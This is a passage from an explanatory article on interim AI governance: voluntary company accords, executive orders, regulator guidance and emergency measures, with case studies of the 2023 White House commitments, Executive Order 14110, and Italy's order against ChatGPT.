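# Interim governance of AI: accords, executive orders, guidance and emergency measures used before laws arrive

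## What an interim instrument is and why AI laws come late

An interim instrument is a measure that governs a risk until a legislature passes a law on it or a law already passed takes effect. Governments and companies have adopted many such measures for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023. Companies have signed public promises at the White House and at international summits, US presidents have issued orders to federal agencies, regulators have explained how existing laws apply to chatbots, and a few authorities have used emergency powers against a particular product.

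Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) calls the underlying difficulty the pacing problem, in which a technology changes society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. It recommends soft law, meaning measures that no court enforces directly, such as codes of conduct and private standards. "Interim" refers only to timing, so an interim instrument can be binding. Many are soft law, but an emergency order binds from the day a regulator signs it.

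Legislatures know years ahead when an election will fall, so they know the deadline for rules on AI-generated fakes of candidates, though they may still miss it. Other risks emerge on a date that only a company knows, or that nobody knows. A developer can finish a frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability of its time), and outsiders may learn what it can do only weeks before release. In the spring of 2026, previews of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, raised concern about how fast attackers might exploit software flaws. By early May, the press was reporting that the US administration might require government clearance before such models were released, according to *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates. No legislature could have passed a statute in that time. The EU has a general AI law, the AI Act, but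 its duties phase in over several years. In the United States, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Why statutes are slow

A statute of this kind must be drafted and voted on, then technical standards must supply the detail, and then companies need a transition period to prepare. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which makes online services legally responsible for protecting their users, especially children, went through all of these steps. *The Southport Inquiry Chronology* (2025), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) compiled for a public inquiry, records the dates.

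Drafting was the longest stage. The government published a green paper, which presents ideas for comment, on 11 October 2017, and a white paper, which sets out the government's plans, on 8 April 2019. It responded to the consultation twice in 2020 and published a draft bill on 12 May 2021. A committee of both Houses spent the rest of that year examining the draft and recommended restructuring it. The bill itself entered Parliament on 17 March 2022, 53 months after the green paper.

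Parliament then took 19 months to pass the bill, and politics accounted for much of that time. The bill stalled in July 2022 around the departure of Prime Minister Boris Johnson, a period that Tech Policy Press' *The UK’s Online Safety Bill* describes as leadership turmoil. In November the new ministers dropped the provisions on material that was legal but harmful to adults, and in December the Commons sent the bill back to committee to examine the replacement clauses. The bill spent most of 2023 in the House of Lords and became law when it received royal assent on 26 October 2023.

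Even after the Online Safety Act passed, little changed for the companies at first, because Parliament had left the detail to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom's *Important dates for Online Safety compliance* gives 16 December 2024 for the first codes of practice on illegal content, 17 March 2025 for the day companies had to comply with the illegal-content duties, and 25 July 2025 for the children's safety duties. It lists July 2026 for the register of a small group of services that will have extra duties. The Act took seven years and five months to go from green paper to binding illegal-content duties. Parliament had the bill for about a fifth of that time, and the other stages took close to six years.

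The UK's unlucky run of governments probably doesn't fully explain its delay, because rule-making inside a single agency, with no votes at all, is about as slow. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 58 significant standards that the workplace safety regulator OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. Its report *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that they took 93 months on average, ranging from 15 months to about 19 years. Officials and experts blamed added procedural requirements, priorities that shifted halfway, and the strict review that courts apply to such standards. Deadlines helped, but the nine standards with a timetable set by Congress or a court still averaged 55 months. Defenders of the process told GAO that it is slow on purpose, to balance protection for workers against the burden on employers. They have a point,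 since a rule that carries fines ought to hold up at a hearing.

Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, observes that AI legislation can go out of date before it clears committee, and that agencies often lack the technical staff to regulate what companies build.

Interim measures can be late even when they have no legal force. In its 2019 White Paper, the British government promised interim codes on terrorism and child sexual abuse online, to apply until the regulator could write binding ones. *Online Harms White Paper*, from the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse, records that the government planned to publish them by the end of 2019 and missed that date. They appeared on 15 December 2020, almost a year late. The UK government's *Interim code of practice on online child sexual exploitation and abuse* (2020) describes its principles as "voluntary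 and non-binding", and the binding codes followed almost exactly four years later.

### Four types of instrument

Interim instruments differ in the legal act that creates them. That act determines who may issue an instrument, who may cancel it and what a company risks by ignoring it.

| Type | Who issues it | Legal force | Who can undo it | What happens to someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
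| Voluntary accord | Companies, often at a government's invitation | None of its own | Each signatory, for itself | Bad publicity, at times a claim of deception |
| Executive action | A president or other head of government | Binds officials; reaches companies through statutes and contracts | The same leader, a successor, the legislature, a court | Officials answer to their superiors; companies may lose government business |
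| Regulator guidance | A regulator or ministry | None of its own; the law behind it binds | The issuing body, or a court that reads the law differently | Nothing for the guidance itself; penalties for breaking the law behind it |
| Emergency measure | An authority with an emergency power in statute | Binds at once | The authority, a court, or an expiry date | The penalties in the statute, such as fines |

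In a voluntary accord, companies make public commitments that no law obliges them to keep. Some scholars do not count these commitments as governance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves them out, with one exception, because the companies that issue them have no mandate to govern. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that AI developers revise their commitments unilaterally and do not have to justify their safety decisions in any forum. Consumer protection law does give such promises some limited legal force. K&L Gates point out that the US Federal Trade Commission already applies it to companies' claims about their AI, including safety claims, so a firm that advertised a safeguard it never built could face a case. But the offence would be misleading customers, so a company that openly withdrew its promise would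 probably not commit one.

Executive action in the United States usually means an executive order, a directive from the president to federal agencies. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that an order has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. Most orders govern officials and affect private parties indirectly. A later president can cancel an order by signing another. Richards gives the example of a notice telling the employees of federal contractors that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush required the notice in April 1992, Bill Clinton revoked the requirement ten months later, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Congress can write an order's terms into a statute, which a later president cannot revoke, or refuse to fund the order. But one study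 that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4 percent of orders.

The people an order is meant to protect often cannot enforce it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a framework for AI governance, urges governments to turn agency duties into rights that affected people can invoke by complaint or lawsuit. It cites the US federal government's removal of a notice duty in 2025 as a warning.

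Regulator guidance is a regulator's statement of how existing law applies to a new situation. Ignoring guidance is not itself illegal, but a company that does so may still be breaking the underlying law if the regulator has read it correctly. A regulator can also enforce that law without issuing guidance first. In 2009, OSHA cited a large retailer after uncontrolled holiday crowds crushed one of its workers to death, relying only on every employer's general duty to keep a workplace free of recognized hazards.

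An emergency measure is a binding order that an authority issues at short notice, often without a prior hearing. A statute must already grant the power to issue it and sets conditions on its use. OSHA may issue emergency temporary standards, but GAO found that it issued none between 1983 and 2012, because it had trouble assembling the evidence the law requires. A regulator facing a new AI model is likely to have the same trouble, since nobody has evidence of harm in the first weeks. Orders also vary in scope. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of stop provisions in forty AI-governance instruments, counts only provisions that halt a system and omits powers to suspend one user while the system keeps running for everyone else.

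An instrument can have features of more than one type. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 offers companies a review that they may decline. The order belongs under executive action because a president can revoke it, but it binds companies no more than a voluntary accord does.

### Four measures

The same four measures apply to every case, whatever its type: adoption lag, coverage, compliance and durability.

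Adoption lag is the number of days between the event that prompts a measure and the measure's adoption. It depends heavily on which event is chosen. The UK's interim code came 617 days after the White Paper, but the abuse it addressed was far older than the White Paper. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a similar metric, the time from the announcement of a new AI capability until regulators acknowledge it or pass legislation aimed at it. That metric suits a new model. For an election, the number of days left before the vote when the measure is adopted is more useful.

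Coverage is the share of potential sources of the harm that the instrument reaches. Every famous developer may sign an accord that still misses the small firm whose tool produces the fakes. The number of companies an instrument addresses can also overstate its coverage. The UK code addressed every company in scope, including small ones, but none had to accept it.

Durability is how long an instrument stays in force and whether its content survives in later rules or practice. The content can outlast the instrument, as when a government cancels an order whose wording later appears in a statute.

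Compliance is the degree to which companies and agencies do what the instrument asks, as far as outsiders can check. If a company promises to test each model for dangerous abilities before release, its own staff run the tests on its own computers, and outsiders get a published summary or nothing. If they get nothing, they cannot tell whether the company ran the tests. A summary is better evidence, but the company chose what went into it. John Carr, who had advised on online safety for over twenty years, told the child abuse inquiry that under self-regulation there was "no visible means of ever confirming" that the industry did what it said. In mining, by contrast, US federal inspectors go into every mine at least twice a year. Without inspectors, a compliance score for a voluntary commitment mostly measures disclosure, and it will favor a company that publishes a lot over one that does more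 of what it promised but publishes less. Promises with a visible product, such as a label on AI-generated images, are easier to check.

### The case for stopgaps and the case against

The obvious argument for interim instruments is speed. Another is that they help a government learn what to legislate. The British government said it would use companies' experience with the interim code to inform the regulator's binding codes. Liu gives a fuller example from cybersecurity. In 2013 a presidential order told the standards agency NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing security risks, and NIST published it in 2014. In 2016 officials rearranged the annual audits of federal agencies to match the framework's categories, and in 2017 another order made agencies use it, with their technology budgets at stake. Contractors adopted it too. Ohio, Utah and other states later gave organizations whose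 security programs followed such standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

Liu contrasts this with the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which the Obama administration launched in 2012 as a voluntary code that it hoped to write into law. Industry called the 2015 draft bill excessive, advocacy groups said it was full of loopholes, and no member of Congress would sponsor it. Liu attributes the difference to the government's control over its agencies' budgets and its purchases from their contractors, whereas it is not Facebook's customer. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only two cases, and the cybersecurity framework is still voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure.

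Temporary measures can also be defended on the grounds that they keep options open while the facts are unclear. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, takes this argument furthest. It cites the mass of rules and case law that grew out of early fear of elevators, and argues that any regulation of new technology should be limited in duration and that doing nothing may sometimes be best. The usual way to limit a rule's duration is a sunset clause, which ends the rule on a set date unless someone renews it.

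However, a stopgap may remove the pressure to legislate. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this for environmental rules in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programs by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, which complicates the case for wide coverage. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. Neither work concerns AI, and an experiment on what people want from government cannot show that a legislature would otherwise have acted.

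The two arguments lead to different predictions, so the AI cases can help test them. If companies and regulators learn from stopgaps, the content of an accord or order should reappear in later binding rules, improved by that experience. If stopgaps instead reduce the pressure to legislate, lawmakers should cite the accord as a reason to wait, and bills should lose sponsors after companies sign. An accord that lapsed with no bill to follow it would fit the second prediction, but it would also fit a legislature that was never going to act, which is hard to rule out in the United States.

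## The 2023 White House commitments and Executive Order 14110

On 21 July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary promises about safety at the request of President Joe Biden's White House. On 30 October Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report to the government on several of the same subjects. Officials presented both as steps towards a law, but Congress passed no such law, and Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

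The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the document that the companies agreed to, describes their promises as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies stated that they intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises an "important bridge to government action". It also said that officials were drafting an executive order and would keep seeking bipartisan legislation.

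Both instruments came quickly by the standards of legislation. The commitments came 233 days after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and 129 days after the release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The order came 334 days after ChatGPT and 230 days after GPT-4.

### Eight promises and sixteen companies

The companies promised to:

1. Test models before release, using people inside and outside the company who try to make them misbehave (the industry calls this red-teaming). The tests should cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias.
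2. Share information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and that a thief would need in order to run it.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or similar markers so that people can tell when sound or images come from AI.
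6. Publish reports on what each major new model can do, where it fails and how the company tested it.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and help students, workers and citizens to understand it.

Some of the commitments are fairly specific. The one on model weights includes limiting access to staff who need it and running a program to detect insider threats. Others barely commit the companies to anything. Under the seventh, companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, without specifying what that would require.

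The scope was also narrower than the headlines suggested. Where a promise mentioned particular models, the July text limited it to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. This excluded models already in use and, read literally, any new model from a company that trailed the leaders. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the September text changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. That version made more sense for the companies that joined in September, few of which were likely to overtake GPT-4.

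Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first companies to sign the commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September 2023. Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024, after it had launched its own AI features. The signatories included most of the leading American developers, but Elon Musk's company xAI was never publicly listed among them. Several signatories, such as the data-analysis company Palantir, did not build frontier models and had little to protect or test under some of the commitments.

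The White House set up no inspections or reporting schedule. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some promises called for third-party oversight but gave no detail on who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

### Scoring the promises

Wang and colleagues, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, did the most thorough check of whether the companies kept their promises. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the commitments, and scored all 16 signatories on each one. They counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they judged each company on its flagship model.

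One indicator covered insider threat detection. The companies had promised a "robust" program, on a par with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. To earn the point, a company had to show that it ran such a program for its models or AI services. The researchers read each company's policies and technical reports, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. Two of them scored every company separately, and each had to supply a source and a quotation. All four discussed and settled any disagreements.

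Wang and colleagues explain these scores in the longer version of their paper. Anthropic passed because its own published security standard indicates that it has an insider risk program. OpenAI failed because the researchers found no evidence of one. Nvidia sells related security services to its customers, but it failed because it had not clearly disclosed that it used them on its own work. Its zero reflects only a lack of public evidence, and it would be surprising if a company whose business depends on trade secrets had no such program. Each point was worth one thirtieth of the total, or 3.3 percentage points.

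OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent. No company helped citizens understand AI in the sustained way the eighth promise required, so all sixteen failed that indicator.

Versions of the study give different averages. The published paper by Wang and colleagues gives 54 percent in its abstract and 53.3 percent in its results, while the journal's web page gives 52 percent. The sixteen company scores listed in the paper's text average 52.5 percent. That list gives Palantir and Scale AI 11 points each, but the detailed score sheet gives them 14 and 12, which accounts for the difference between 52.5 and 53.3. Because of these discrepancies, "just over half" is the most precise average the study supports.

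The study's best-known finding is that companies averaged only 17 percent on protecting model weights and eleven of them scored zero. That average counts Palantir as a zero. The score sheet, however, gives Palantir all three points by default, on the grounds that it does not develop frontier models, which raises the average to 23 percent. The table uses the 17 percent figure and otherwise follows the score sheet.

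| Promise | Indicators | Average score | Companies on zero | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 | 2 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 | 2 |
| Model weight security | 3 | 17% | 11 | 0 |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 | 3 |
| Watermarks and provenance | 4 | 92% | 1 | 14 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 | 1 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 | 1 |
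| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 | 0 |

The 92 percent score for watermarking overstates the companies' performance. Half of them made no models that generate sound or images, and they passed automatically. The other eight averaged about 84 percent, still the highest score for any commitment. By the time of the scoring, six of those eight sat on the steering committee of an industry coalition that sets standards for labeling content. At least one of the six, Amazon, joined the committee in 2024, after it had made the commitment.

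The low score on securing model weights is more worrying, since stolen weights would let someone run a model without its developer's safeguards. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points. But a few of the zeros are less worrying than they look. Meta, for example, let anyone download the weights of its flagship model, Llama 3.3, so it only had to keep them secret before release. Companies also have a good reason not to describe their defenses in detail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that some disclosure must be possible, because at least one company met each of the three indicators.

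### What a disclosure score can and cannot show

The score reflects what companies choose to tell the public. This is worth measuring because public trust was one of the commitments' three stated aims and outsiders had no other way to check. Readers can also trace each mark to a document and dispute it. However, only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything, so a firm could keep most of the others in private and still score badly.

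High scores are open to doubt as well. The researchers gave credit for steps in the right direction even where a company's other conduct went the opposite way. Meta passed on protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Google, Microsoft and Meta all received the point for including AI systems in their reward programs. *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a one-year review in the AI policy publication *Transformer*, cites Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, who said these programs excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards.

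The two accounts conflict on OpenAI. Transformer reported that OpenAI's reward program excluded issues with its models, while Wang and colleagues credited the company with having expanded the program to cover them. The two may have counted different things as model issues. Transformer also relayed a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. Wang and colleagues could not take that into account because of how they designed their study.

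The scoring is also somewhat noisy. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 yes-or-no decisions, or 76 percent, which the researchers call substantial agreement. But the scorers would have agreed about half the time if each had given passes at random, at roughly the rate in the final scores, so 76 percent is moderate. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises. A difference of a few points between two companies therefore means little. The 70-point gap between OpenAI and Apple is meaningful, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

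Whether the promises changed what companies did is the hardest question for any such study to answer. Wang and colleagues took no baseline from before July 2023, so their scores cannot separate new conduct from old. *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, from the federal technology news site FedScoop, similarly notes that many of the promises dealt with matters the firms were likely to work on anyway. Some effects on openness are easier to see. Google, Salesforce and others published updates on their progress against the list, which they would have had no reason to write without it. Anthropic set up a web page that matched each of its public commitments to what it had done.

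The gap between early and late signatories is consistent with the view that companies mostly promised what they already did. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence before the cutoff, so the July group's extra 53 days can hardly explain the 24-point difference. The researchers suggest that the July companies' business practices suited the promises better. Inflection's score fits this explanation, since the company signed in July but scored 37 percent, about the same as the weaker September firms. The other six July signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, and they averaged 74 percent. The ten signatories outside the forum averaged 41 percent. The kind of company seems to matter more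 than the date of signing, and the White House had approached the leading developers first.

For future accords, the researchers recommend precise wording, commitments suited to each company's role, and a public progress report, perhaps six months after signing. Such a report would take little effort and would have settled many of the 480 decisions.

### How the order made reporting compulsory

Executive Order 14110 turned part of the list into a legal duty. Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order used that term for a large general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such a company had to tell the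 government about:

- its current and planned training, including how it protected the process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how it guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what it had done about them

Until the standards agency NIST issued guidance on testing, the reports had to include the results of any tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Companies had volunteered to work on most of these subjects in the first and third promises in July, and the order, issued 101 days later, required them to report on them. That fits the idea that stopgaps feed into binding rules. It is weak evidence that officials learned from the promises, though, because they had little time to gain experience with them and were already drafting the order by September.

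The order used computing power to determine who had to report. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual additions, multiplications and the like. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report where they were and how powerful they were. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data center, had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. At that speed, a cluster would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to train a model that reached the 10^26 threshold. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, and at a third of it the training would take about five weeks.

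Computing power is a practical measure because a company knows the figure before it starts training, whereas nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists. But computing power does not directly measure danger, and a developer that finds a more efficient method can build a more capable model below the threshold. The order allowed for this by applying its thresholds only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better conditions, which the Secretary then had to update regularly.

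An executive order needs legal authority to bind private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law that lets a president ensure that American industry can supply the country's defense. One provision authorizes the government to demand information from companies, including for studies of whether industry can meet that need.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the argument in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It said that makers of aircraft, tanks, satellites and security software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know how many companies were developing the most capable models, whether those models were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The government also had to prepare the defense industry for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons. The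 argument is coherent, but it had to present a general worry about dangerous AI as a question of military supply. No court ruled on whether the statute covers that use.

Even when the reporting duty was fully in force, section 4.2 let the government demand information but not delay or forbid a model's release. Under the Defense Production Act, a person who willfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a company of this size, or up to a year in prison. Commerce also had to keep the answers confidential, so the public could learn only that reports existed.

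A separate section of the order covered foreign customers of American cloud-computing companies. It relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that Barack Obama had declared in 2015. It directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model that could help in cyberattacks.

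### How many deadlines the agencies met

Most of the order consisted of instructions to federal agencies, many with deadlines of 90, 180 or 270 days. By the administration's account, agencies met all of them. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that the 90-day tasks were complete. On 26 July 2024, the 270-day deadline, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported the same for the 270-day tasks. On the order's first anniversary, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) counted more than one hundred actions, all completed on schedule.

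On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline in Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful AI models. By October, according to the White House, developers had reported their red-team results, their plans to train such models and their large computing clusters to the department.

The July list counted some actions as "complete" even though their results were still drafts or had not been published. The AI Safety Institute, a new testing body inside the Commerce Department, had released its guidelines on preventing misuse of models only as a draft for comment. Commerce had "prepared" a report on models with freely available weights, but the public could not yet read it. FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* noted that some details of the 270-day actions were not immediately public.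 The White House was assessing its own agencies and had reason to be generous. Still, many of the outputs were published, which gave outsiders more to check than they had for most of the companies' promises.

Agencies could also finish the tasks in months, because they involved drafting guidance, running pilot projects and appointing people. The government hired more than 250 AI specialists. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and to apply safeguards when their use of AI could affect people's rights or safety. A pilot program gave more than 150 research teams access to computing power and other AI resources.

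Binding rules for private companies took much longer. The January survey was a single round of questions, so Commerce needed a regulation to make reporting regular. It published its proposal on 11 September 2024, 317 days after the order. Companies would have reported every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. The plans mattered most because a training run near the threshold could start and finish between two reports. A company that dropped below the threshold would have had to file seven more reports confirming that nothing had changed. Comments closed on 11 October, less than a month before the presidential election.

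### Revocation and what outlasted it

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148. The revoked order had lasted 448 days. On 23 January 2025, Executive Order 14179 told officials to review what agencies had done under Executive Order 14110 and to undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

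When the Biden administration left office, neither the quarterly reporting rule nor the cloud-computing rule, which Commerce had proposed in January 2024, was final, and the guidelines on misuse were still in draft. If Commerce had finalized the reporting rule in 2024, the new administration would have needed another rule-making to repeal it. Instead, it could let the proposal drop. The survey power survived because it comes from the Defense Production Act, and a president can use it again as long as Congress keeps that part of the Act in force.

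The measures that outlasted the order usually had some other support. Several agencies had written rules under their own statutory authority, such as the health department's transparency requirements for AI in certified medical-records software, so revoking the order did not end them. Agencies also kept their chief AI officers, because the budget office retained the role when it replaced Biden's memoranda in April 2025.

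Vice President Kamala Harris announced the AI Safety Institute at the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023, days after Biden signed the order. In 2024 the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Testing before release continued after both the order and the Biden administration had ended, and it appears again in Executive Order 14409 of 2026. The Congressional Research Service finds some of the new order's tasks similar to those in Biden's.

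The institute also connects the voluntary commitments to the executive order. All sixteen signatories earned the point for joining a safety forum through their membership of its consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements. Companies found that promise easier to keep, or at least to prove, once a government body existed to receive the information.

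The commitments were not a legal instrument that Trump could revoke, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid them. After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen companies whether they would still keep them. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements that did not answer the question, and the article quotes nothing from the other seven. The three companies that gave a clear answer had scored no more than 50 percent in the Wang study, while none of the four highest scorers gave one. A company's willingness to reaffirm the commitments is evidently a poor guide to how much it discloses.

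In interviews with FedScoop, Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute expected companies to face much less pressure to be open about their training data and the risks of their models. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in the issues the commitments covered, whatever happened to the commitments as a formal mechanism.

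The commitments were to end once regulation covered substantially the same issues. Congress has not passed such regulation, so by their own terms they should still apply in the United States. In December 2025 Trump signed another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which still referred to working with Congress towards a national standard. The commitments do not specify whose regulations would end them, so a company could argue that the EU's AI Act has already released it from some of its promises. No company has had to make that argument. The White House never required progress reports, so a signatory could stop keeping its promises without notifying anyone. When the White House turned to companies again in 2026, it used a new accord.

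## Emergency orders against ChatGPT in 2023 and Grok in 2026

Italy in 2023 and three Southeast Asian countries in 2026 took emergency action against chatbots without using a law about AI. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued a binding order against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, almost four months before the White House announced its first voluntary commitments and more than a year before the EU adopted its AI Act. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users, changed several features that the Garante had objected to, and reopened the service on 28 April. In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualized images of women and children without their consent. All three governments lifted their blocks within about three weeks.

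### How a privacy law closed ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed names, email addresses and part of subscribers' credit card details. The Garante opened an inquiry after reading press reports, and on 30 March its president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed an urgent order. The breach was small. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which fined OpenAI, gives 440 as the number of Italian users it might have affected.

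*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) summarizes the order's four grounds. OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data. It had no proper legal basis for using that data to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. Nothing stopped children under 13 from using it, although OpenAI's terms excluded them.

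The power came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national authority temporarily or permanently limit, or even ban, the "processing" of personal data. Processing covers almost anything an organization does with information about an identifiable person, including storing it. A chatbot with user accounts cannot run without processing personal data, so a limit on processing can shut down the product. When a company has its main EU office in one country, that country's authority normally takes the lead under the "one-stop shop" system. The Garante treated OpenAI as a company with no EU base, which left each national authority free to act on its own territory.

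OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate. Its managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April, and on 11 April the board agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met certain conditions. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out nine. OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April. The top six rows of the table cover these seven.

| Condition | What OpenAI did |
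|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it trains models on their data | Published a new privacy policy and help pages |
| Let both groups object to that use | Offered an online form |
| Correct false personal data, or delete it if correction is impossible | Took requests by form and email, and kept researching correction |
| Show the privacy notice before people register | Put links on the home, log-in and registration pages |
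| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training | Cited "legitimate interest", which does not require consent |
| Ask users their age | Asked new users for a date of birth and turned away those under 13 |
| Submit an age-verification plan by 31 May and start using it by 30 September | Listed options in May and chose an outside firm, Yoti, in September |
| Run an information campaign by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante | Ran newspaper notices and an interview that the Garante had not approved |

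ChatGPT returned 29 days after the order and two days before the deadline. Some of the changes were weak, since a twelve-year-old could pass the age check by typing an earlier year of birth. But the changes matched the conditions, and many were in place within three weeks, so it is hard to attribute most of them to anything but the order. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI would have done none of this voluntarily. It also says pressure from European regulators helped lead OpenAI to set up a European presence. That is probably too strong. OpenAI had drafted a privacy impact assessment by 24 February 2023, and by its own account it set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March, six days before the order.

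### How the fine fell

The emergency order was provisional, pending a full investigation. The Garante notified OpenAI of formal charges on 26 January 2024 and fined it €15 million on 2 November 2024, 19 months after the order. The fine was about 1.6 percent of OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023. It comprised €9 million for the missing legal basis, poor transparency and lack of age checks, €320,000 for failing to notify the Garante of the data breach, and €5.68 million for not properly running the information campaign. OpenAI also had to pay for a new six-month campaign.

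On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision, based on when OpenAI's EU base was recognized (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Irish data protection authority had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante brought its charges. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, had advised in 2019 that a pending case should pass to the new lead authority when a company sets up an EU base before the final decision. The Garante accepted this for continuing violations, and had sent Ireland the complaint about false information, but it argued that it could still punish violations that were already over.

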